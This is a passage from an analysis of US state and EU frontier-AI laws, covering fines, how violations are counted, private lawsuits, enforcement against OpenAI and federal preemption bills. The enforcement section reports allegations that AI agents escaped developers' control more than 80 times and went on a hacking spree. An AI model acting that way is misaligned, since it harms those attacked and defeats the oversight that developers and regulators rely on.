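| Text | First violation | Share of revenue | Later violation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
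| SB 1047, $100 million model | $10 million | 0.02% | $30 million | 0.06% |
| SB 1047, $1 billion model | $100 million | 0.2% | $300 million | 0.6% |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | 0.02% | $30 million | 0.06% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | 0.002% | $3 million | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $1.5 billion | 3% |

A company of this size takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes. The European maximum is about eleven days of its revenue. That maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company, because the Commission must use turnover from the preceding financial year rather than the latest month's turnover multiplied by twelve.

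The RAISE Act as passed set the same maximum fines that SB 1047 would have set for the cheapest covered model. SB 1047's maximum fines would have risen with spending on compute, so a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model at half the cost would have halved its maximum fine. Basing the maximum on a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, but revenue bears little relation to how dangerous a particular model is.

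The flat fines take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. For a developer with $600 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is about 0.17% of that, more than eighty times the share for the $50 billion company. Developers with revenue below $500 million don't face the fine. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model for $278 million could have owed up to $27.8 million for a first harmful violation under SB 1047 and $10 million under the RAISE Act as passed. It could owe €15 million in the EU, but would owe nothing under SB 53's penalty clause.

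### What counts as one violation

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million "per violation" but doesn't define a violation. This matters in disputes like the one in September 2026 between the Midas Project and OpenAI over missing risk tiers. If a court found that a similar company had wrongly left out the tiers for four categories of risk in each of three releases, and that the omissions lasted 100 days, it would have to decide whether to count violations by category, release or day.

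| How the court counts | Violations | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision to leave out the tiers | 1 | $1 million (0.002%) | $1 million (0.002%) | $10 million (0.02%) |
| Each release | 3 | $3 million (0.006%) | $7 million (0.014%) | $70 million (0.14%) |
| Each missing tier | 12 | $12 million (0.024%) | $34 million (0.068%) | $340 million (0.68%) |
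| Each day | 100 | $100 million (0.2%) | $298 million (0.6%) | $2.98 billion (6%) |

The percentages are shares of $50 billion in revenue. In the New York columns, the first violation costs the lower amount and each later violation costs the higher amount.

Counting by release seems most natural, because every new model needs its own transparency report. The attorney general could also reasonably argue for twelve violations, since the company would have broken twelve separate promises. Counting days is harder to defend in New York. Section 1428 expressly sets DIGIT's registration penalty per day, while § 1427 doesn't mention days, which suggests that legislators deliberately left a daily fine out of § 1427. SB 53 doesn't mention days either.

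A court is unlikely to count each reader of a misleading system card as a separate violation of SB 53. If 100 million people saw the card, a penalty of $1 million for each would total $100 trillion. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and SB 53 requires the amount to reflect the severity of the violation.

New York sets a higher penalty for a "subsequent" violation, but the term is ambiguous. A developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has found the company at fault. On that reading, all twelve missing tiers would be first violations in the first lawsuit, and the maximum under the amended Act would fall from $34 million to $12 million. SB 1047 had the same ambiguity. For a $1 billion model and three violations that each caused harm, the maximum would have been $300 million on the developer's reading and $700 million otherwise.

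### Private lawsuits

Both versions of the RAISE Act state that they create no private right of action, so only the state can sue over a breach of the Act itself. SB 53 lacks such a clause, but it allows only the attorney general to seek its civil penalty. California courts rarely infer a right to sue unless legislators clearly intended one, so a private suit directly under SB 53 would probably fail too. SB 1047 also did not address private suits over its safety duties.

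California law does give customers an indirect way to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, someone who has lost money because of an unlawful business practice can sue to get it back. California's Supreme Court confirmed in 2013 that such a claim can rest on a statute that gives individuals no right to sue. Suppose a law firm pays for a model because the developer promised outside security tests in its framework, and the developer skips them. The firm could argue that violating the framework was unlawful and ask for a refund.

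A firm that sued a developer couldn't claim the $1 million penalty or damages for lost business. The developer would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement of SB 53 for the attorney general. But the enforcement clause reserves only the civil penalty, and section 5(c) preserves remedies under existing law, so the firm has at least a fair argument that it can sue.

The same firm would have a weaker claim in New York. Section 349 of the General Business Law lets people sue over deceptive practices, and section 1424 of the amended RAISE Act preserves that right. But New York's highest court held in 2013 that breaking another statute is not enough for a section 349 claim. The firm would have to prove that the developer's promise was deceptive and that the developer's conduct was aimed at consumers generally. A negotiated contract between two businesses usually doesn't meet the second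 requirement. People who suffer physical harm can still sue for negligence in either state.

SB 53 gives covered employees a clear right to sue a developer that retaliates against them, and to recover attorney's fees if they win. They can also ask for a temporary order, for example to get a job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up, and the developer can't suspend the order merely by appealing.

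In the EU, the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, although businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider (Article 89). The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, may matter more to victims. It treats software as a product, so people who suffer injury or property damage from defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

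### Blaming somebody else

Section 1427(3) of the amended RAISE Act protects a developer's ability to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. SB 53 has no such clause. The RAISE clause could be a serious loophole, because a terrorist, a thief or a careless customer will usually share the blame for a disaster.

The clause probably has little effect on fines. It preserves an argument but doesn't require a court to accept it, and the state can fine a developer without proving that the developer caused any harm. Suppose thieves use stolen weights to injure a worker, and the developer doesn't report the incident within 72 hours. The developer can blame the thieves for the injury, but not for its own failure to report. At most, it can argue that the violation was less severe because the thieves caused the injury.

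The clause would have mattered more in the June 2025 version, where the attorney general could sue over an unreasonable risk of critical harm and the two sides would have argued about causation. That version also let a developer blame others for damage resulting from "a violation of this article", words the amendment removed. The clause was poorly drafted, because it began "Nothing in this subdivision" when the subdivision contained only the clause itself. The amended version says "Nothing in this article".

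### Whether $1 million deters anyone

A fine deters a violation only if the company expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual sales has promised a month of safety trials for a new model that will raise its sales by 2%. Skipping the trials would bring in about $83 million in extra sales. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would gain more in sales than it would pay under SB 53 unless a court found at least 84 violations and imposed the maximum fine of $1 million for each.

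Under the EU's ceiling, a 1 in 18 chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset the $83 million in extra sales. Under SB 1047, the chance of the $100 million fine for a first violation would have had to be more than 83%, and the state could have sought that fine only after harm or an imminent threat. These figures somewhat overstate the gain because they ignore the costs of making the extra sales, but courts also seldom impose the maximum fine.

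A possible $1 million fine gives a company good reason to comply with SB 53's filing duties. Publishing a framework on time or sending Cal OES a short report might take a few days of a lawyer's work, so the company gains little by refusing. The fine is less suited to enforcing expensive promises in a framework.

The first possible answer to the objection that the fine is trivial is that penalties add up over repeated violations. The total rises if a court counts many separate violations, as the table above shows, and New York triples the maximum for each violation after the first. But even twelve violations would cost the $50 billion company at most $12 million in California.

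Damage to a company's reputation could matter more than the fine. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to fear a court finding that it lied about safety. The threat is weaker when the company and outsiders disagree about what its framework means, because customers can't easily tell who is right.

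A lawsuit also brings discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. For a company with embarrassing test results, this could be worse than any fine. Victims might use the disclosed records in other cases, though judges can keep sensitive ones confidential. But the low penalty limit partly undermines this threat too, since a company can immediately offer the full $1 million and hope to settle before it has to hand over documents. The attorney general can refuse, but would then have to spend public money on a case with little more to gain. SB 1047 would have let the state recover its legal costs, but SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for this.

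Shareholders may also sue under federal securities law if a company's false safety claims affect its share price, and they may ask for far more than $1 million. This threat is strongest for companies with publicly traded shares, and it gives companies little reason to address a danger that investors don't know or care about.

One argument against only raising the fine for breaking a framework is that companies write their own promises under SB 53, so a fine of $500 million would give their lawyers a strong reason to promise less. A larger fine would work better alongside minimum standards that a company can't remove from its framework. The EU can more safely set fines as a percentage of turnover because providers must reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain.

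### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, and the amended RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. In the first prominent accusation, in February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reports that the case could have become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

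The Hugging Face hack in July led to a stronger response. In August, state attorneys general complained in a letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

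California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about those safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

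Two of them closely resemble conduct that SB 53 penalises: making misleading safety claims and breaking one's own safety plan. If the state could show that OpenAI's conduct also violated SB 53, it could treat the violation as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The older laws have advantages for a prosecutor. The Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 fine is small, but courts can impose it for each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations under that law and a related one. In a public nuisance case, a court can also order the defendant to pay for removing the danger. Such a case doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, which the state said the hack did not meet.

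The suit also shows why discovery matters. The state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that it has sued, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce more.

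Florida had already used a similar approach. On 1 June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The suit relies on the state's consumer protection law and common-law claims such as negligence. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction and damages. That is a hundredth of SB 53's maximum per violation, but the total could be far larger if the court counts each user or conversation as a separate violation.

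## How far one compliance programme can satisfy all the laws

A large developer can write one safety framework for California and New York and reuse much of it in the EU. But it has to file separately in each place, because neither state accepts a filing made to the other or to the European Commission. Congress could replace both state laws with a national one, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

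### What New York copied

New York repealed its June 2025 text and took most of the replacement from California. These two clauses come from GovBuddy's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's final text:

| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| A type of reportable incident | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | The same words |
| The framework | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following" | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following" |

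The main differences that remain are:

- New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, against 15 days in California
- New York's registration, fees and rulemaking office
- New York's higher fines for repeat violations
- DIGIT's control over the schedule for internal-use summaries
- New York's territorial clause and research exemptions
- California's whistleblower chapter

A company can handle several differences between the California and New York laws by following the stricter rule in both states. It can report every incident within 72 hours, write its framework in the detail New York requires, and send both states quarterly summaries. Cooley concludes that a single approach is feasible if the company accounts for the differences. The company would still have to register in New York and run an anonymous reporting channel in California separately.

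Using one framework for both laws increases the total penalties for breaking it. If the company skips a test it promised, it violates both laws, and each attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The extra detail written for New York also binds the company in California. If the framework promises trials with twelve biologists and the company uses eight, California could sue, even though SB 53 might have accepted a vaguer promise.

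Courts in the two states may also interpret the same words differently. In the example of the sales agents that send false invoices for eleven months, a Californian court could treat the scheme as "a single incident" while a New York court counted each invoice separately, and neither decision would bind the other court. When a legislature copies another state's statute, American courts often presume that it also adopted the existing interpretation of that state's courts. That presumption is little help here, because no court is known to have interpreted SB 53 by the time New York copied it.

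Section 5(b) of SB 53 also directs courts to read the law liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's law has no such instruction, so a California judge has an extra reason to choose the broader reading. In New York, DIGIT can settle some of these questions by regulation before a case reaches court. For example, if it defined a "substantially modified" model to include monthly coding updates, developers would have to publish a report on their websites every month, where Californians could read it too.

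### Using a federal reporting standard instead

Both later laws let a developer replace the state's incident-reporting rules with a federal standard. The procedure is in section 22757.13(h)–(j) of SB 53 and § 1422(8)–(10) of the amended RAISE Act:

1. Cal OES or DIGIT may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must set incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to the state.
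2. A developer declares to the state office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it violates state law.
5. The office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. The developer can also withdraw its declaration.

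The fourth step could make voluntary federal guidance binding. A company that ignored the guidance might face no federal penalty, but it would violate state law if it had declared that it would follow the guidance. It is less certain that the state could fine the company, because the penalty clauses cover a failure to report an incident. If the guidance also required a later report on the incident's cause, and the company sent only the first report, it could argue that it had reported the incident and owed no fine.

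California's clause covers the whole of section 22757.13, while New York's covers only subdivision 3 of § 1422. This makes little practical difference, because developers' only duties under section 22757.13 concern incidents. A developer would still have to send summaries of internal-use risk, because another section requires them.

A more important difference is that New York requires developers to send DIGIT copies of their federal incident reports when they file them. SB 53 has no such requirement, although Cooley says the New York mechanism mirrors California's. If every developer used the federal route, Cal OES might receive no incident reports from them. Its yearly report to legislators would then contain almost nothing, because it covers only incidents the office has reviewed.

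A federal standard could also qualify in one state and not the other. A 15-day deadline, like the one in the Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill, would match California's, but DIGIT would have trouble calling it substantially equivalent to New York's 72 hours.

Neither office is publicly known to have designated a federal standard. The most obvious candidate would be a federal law on reporting frontier AI incidents, which Congress has not yet passed.

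SB 1047, by contrast, would have required California's own guidance and audit rules to be consistent with federal guidance, but would not have let a developer follow a federal standard in place of the state's. A company that had already reported a theft of model weights to the federal government would still have had to report it to California's attorney general within 72 hours.

### Reusing documents in the EU

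The EU Code of Practice and the two state laws require similar sets of documents, but each set has gaps that a company would have to fill:

| EU Code document | Closest state document | What to add for the states | What to add for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Frontier AI framework | Publication, and any of the ten required subjects it lacks | Harmful manipulation, a search for other systemic risks, and justified criteria for accepting risk |
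| Model Report | Transparency report | Publication by the release date, a way to contact the company, and details such as supported languages and intended uses | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, how the model should behave, and any reports by outside evaluators |
| Serious-incident report | Critical safety incident report | Why the event meets the state definition, and whether internal use was involved | The chain of events, regular updates, and a final report on the root cause |

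The framework is the easiest document to use for both the EU and the states. For both, the company describes which dangerous abilities it tests for, what result would worry it, and what it would then do. The main additional work for the EU is justifying how much risk the company accepts, which neither state requires.

Both states also accept the transparency report as part of a larger document (section 22757.12(c)(3) of SB 53 and § 1421(3)(c) of the RAISE Act). A company could therefore publish a shortened Model Report and add the missing items, though the AI Office would still need the full version.

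OpenAI's May 2026 framework is an example of this overlap. Its four risk categories closely match the four risks named in the EU Code. One is harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't cover, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with the EU in mind as well.

Combining the documents in this way creates a legal risk. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework", so a commitment made for the EU might become enforceable in California. The company could reply that section 22757.11(g) defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, which excludes a section on manipulation. That argument is reasonable, but a company could avoid the dispute by stating in the document which commitments apply only in the EU.

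Neither the states nor the EU formally recognises the other's filings. The states' substitution procedure is only for federal documents, so Cal OES and DIGIT could not use it to designate the EU Code. A framework filed or published under a state law has no special status under the Code. The AI Office can read a company's Californian documents, but it still has to check whether the company has done what the Code requires.

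### The executive order and the courts

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", conflicting state law. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A president can't do this by issuing an order unless Congress has given the executive branch that power.

President Trump's December 2025 order lacks the force of law and does not take effect by itself, according to Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push*, so it left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. It tells federal agencies to act against state laws that the administration considers "the most onerous and excessive", a phrase Covington quotes.

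The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Department of Justice to challenge state laws in court. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to identify burdensome state laws, particularly those that require changes to a model's outputs or compel disclosures, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't require changes to outputs, but they work mainly by compelling disclosure.

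A challenger could argue that SB 53's disclosure requirements violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California found that part of a state law was probably unconstitutional because it required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. California could reply that SB 53 mostly requires facts about tests and safeguards, which is closer to ordinary product disclosure. The hardest parts to defend might be those that require a company to give its opinion on how dangerous its model is.

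The task force could also argue that the states are interfering with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. New York's law expressly requires a connection to the state. SB 53 doesn't, but Cooley points out that California's courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

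No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known. The Trump administration has concentrated on other kinds of AI law. A federal proposal in July 2026 named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The Minnesota case shows that the department is willing to go to court, but a ban on a kind of image raises different questions from a duty to publish a safety plan.

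### Bills in Congress

Congress is the larger threat to the state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework urging Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) explains that the framework did not itself change the law. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on the proposal, objects that it would override state laws "in the most important places" and replace them with "essentially nothing". Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a draft that would also preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review.

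Later proposals offered more in exchange. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal requirements for frontier models with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the federal requirements with the state laws.

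The two representatives then introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. In several respects it is stronger than the state laws it would displace. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would:

- require annual independent audits of large frontier developers
- require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are good enough
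- count stolen weights and loss of control as reportable incidents, apparently even if nobody is hurt
- treat help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk
- let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk

Unlike SB 53, the bill expressly imposes daily fines of up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules. A company that left out a required document for 100 days could owe $100 million.

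To count as a large developer, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would still be exempt from the framework and audit duties, as it is under SB 53, but it would have to include risk assessments in its transparency report.

In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could leave existing state laws in force. But according to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors evidently want to displace those too. If the bill passed with this wording, the first lawsuits would probably be about whether "new" exempts existing laws.

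SB 53's whistleblower chapter might survive, because employee protection is not on Section 9's list. That would matter because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill would also preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally, so California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

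The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version (Targeted News Service), but the full text is still to come, so the details above may change. Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The first two provisions would restore at national level ideas that California and New York abandoned. Like the Lieu–Moran bill, these proposals must pass by early January or start again in the next Congress.

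### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes the standards as voluntary. A voluntary agreement can't preempt a state law, so a company that keeps every promise in the accord must still comply with SB 53.

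Cal OES and DIGIT probably couldn't accept the accord in place of their reporting rules either. Even if the accord counted as a federal guidance document, its commitments on controls and audits would not be a standard for reporting incidents.

However, state law could make some of the accord's promises enforceable. If a company's framework says that an outside auditor will check its controls every year, both states can fine the company for failing to do this. If the company publicly claims that an audit approved its management of catastrophic risk when the audit did not, it may violate the rule against misleading statements. A company that wants the accord to stay only morally binding therefore has a reason to keep it out of its framework.

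### One national rule or several state laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). California's legislators accepted a version of this argument for their own state. Section 5(f) of SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

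The patchwork argument is fairly weak against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because their main requirements are nearly identical and apply to a handful of companies that can afford the extra lawyers. The argument gets stronger as more states pass their own laws. Illinois has already added an audit requirement, and a fourth state could require a different kind of test or set a 24-hour deadline for reporting every incident.

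A better case for national rules rests on what the federal government can do. Its intelligence agencies know more than Cal OES does about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and a single office that received every incident report could spot a pattern sooner. The White House also argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. These are good reasons for a federal law, but they don't show that states must stop regulating. Many federal environmental laws set a minimum and let states go further.

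States can also try out different rules. CSIS describes them as laboratories whose attempts could provide a blueprint for a federal law, though it finds that only the more modest attempts have succeeded. Illinois, for example, enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, and the FRONTIER Act would extend it to the whole country. If Congress had banned state frontier laws in 2025, Illinois could not have done so.

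State laws also provide a backup if federal officials lose interest. The FRONTIER Act partly preserves this backup by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek penalties. But they could enforce only the federal rules, so they couldn't respond if a federal agency weakened those rules or failed to update them.

In a commentary on the June draft, LawAI argued that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". One possible compromise is a narrow clause that would exempt a company from a state reporting rule only while an equally strict federal rule was in force, which is roughly how the states' own substitution procedure works.

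The EU has largely settled this question for its 27 member states. The AI Act applies directly in all of them, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer doesn't need separate frameworks for France and Germany. The AI Act both made the rules uniform and set developers' duties, whereas the White House's March framework asked Congress to remove state rules without proposing comparable federal ones.
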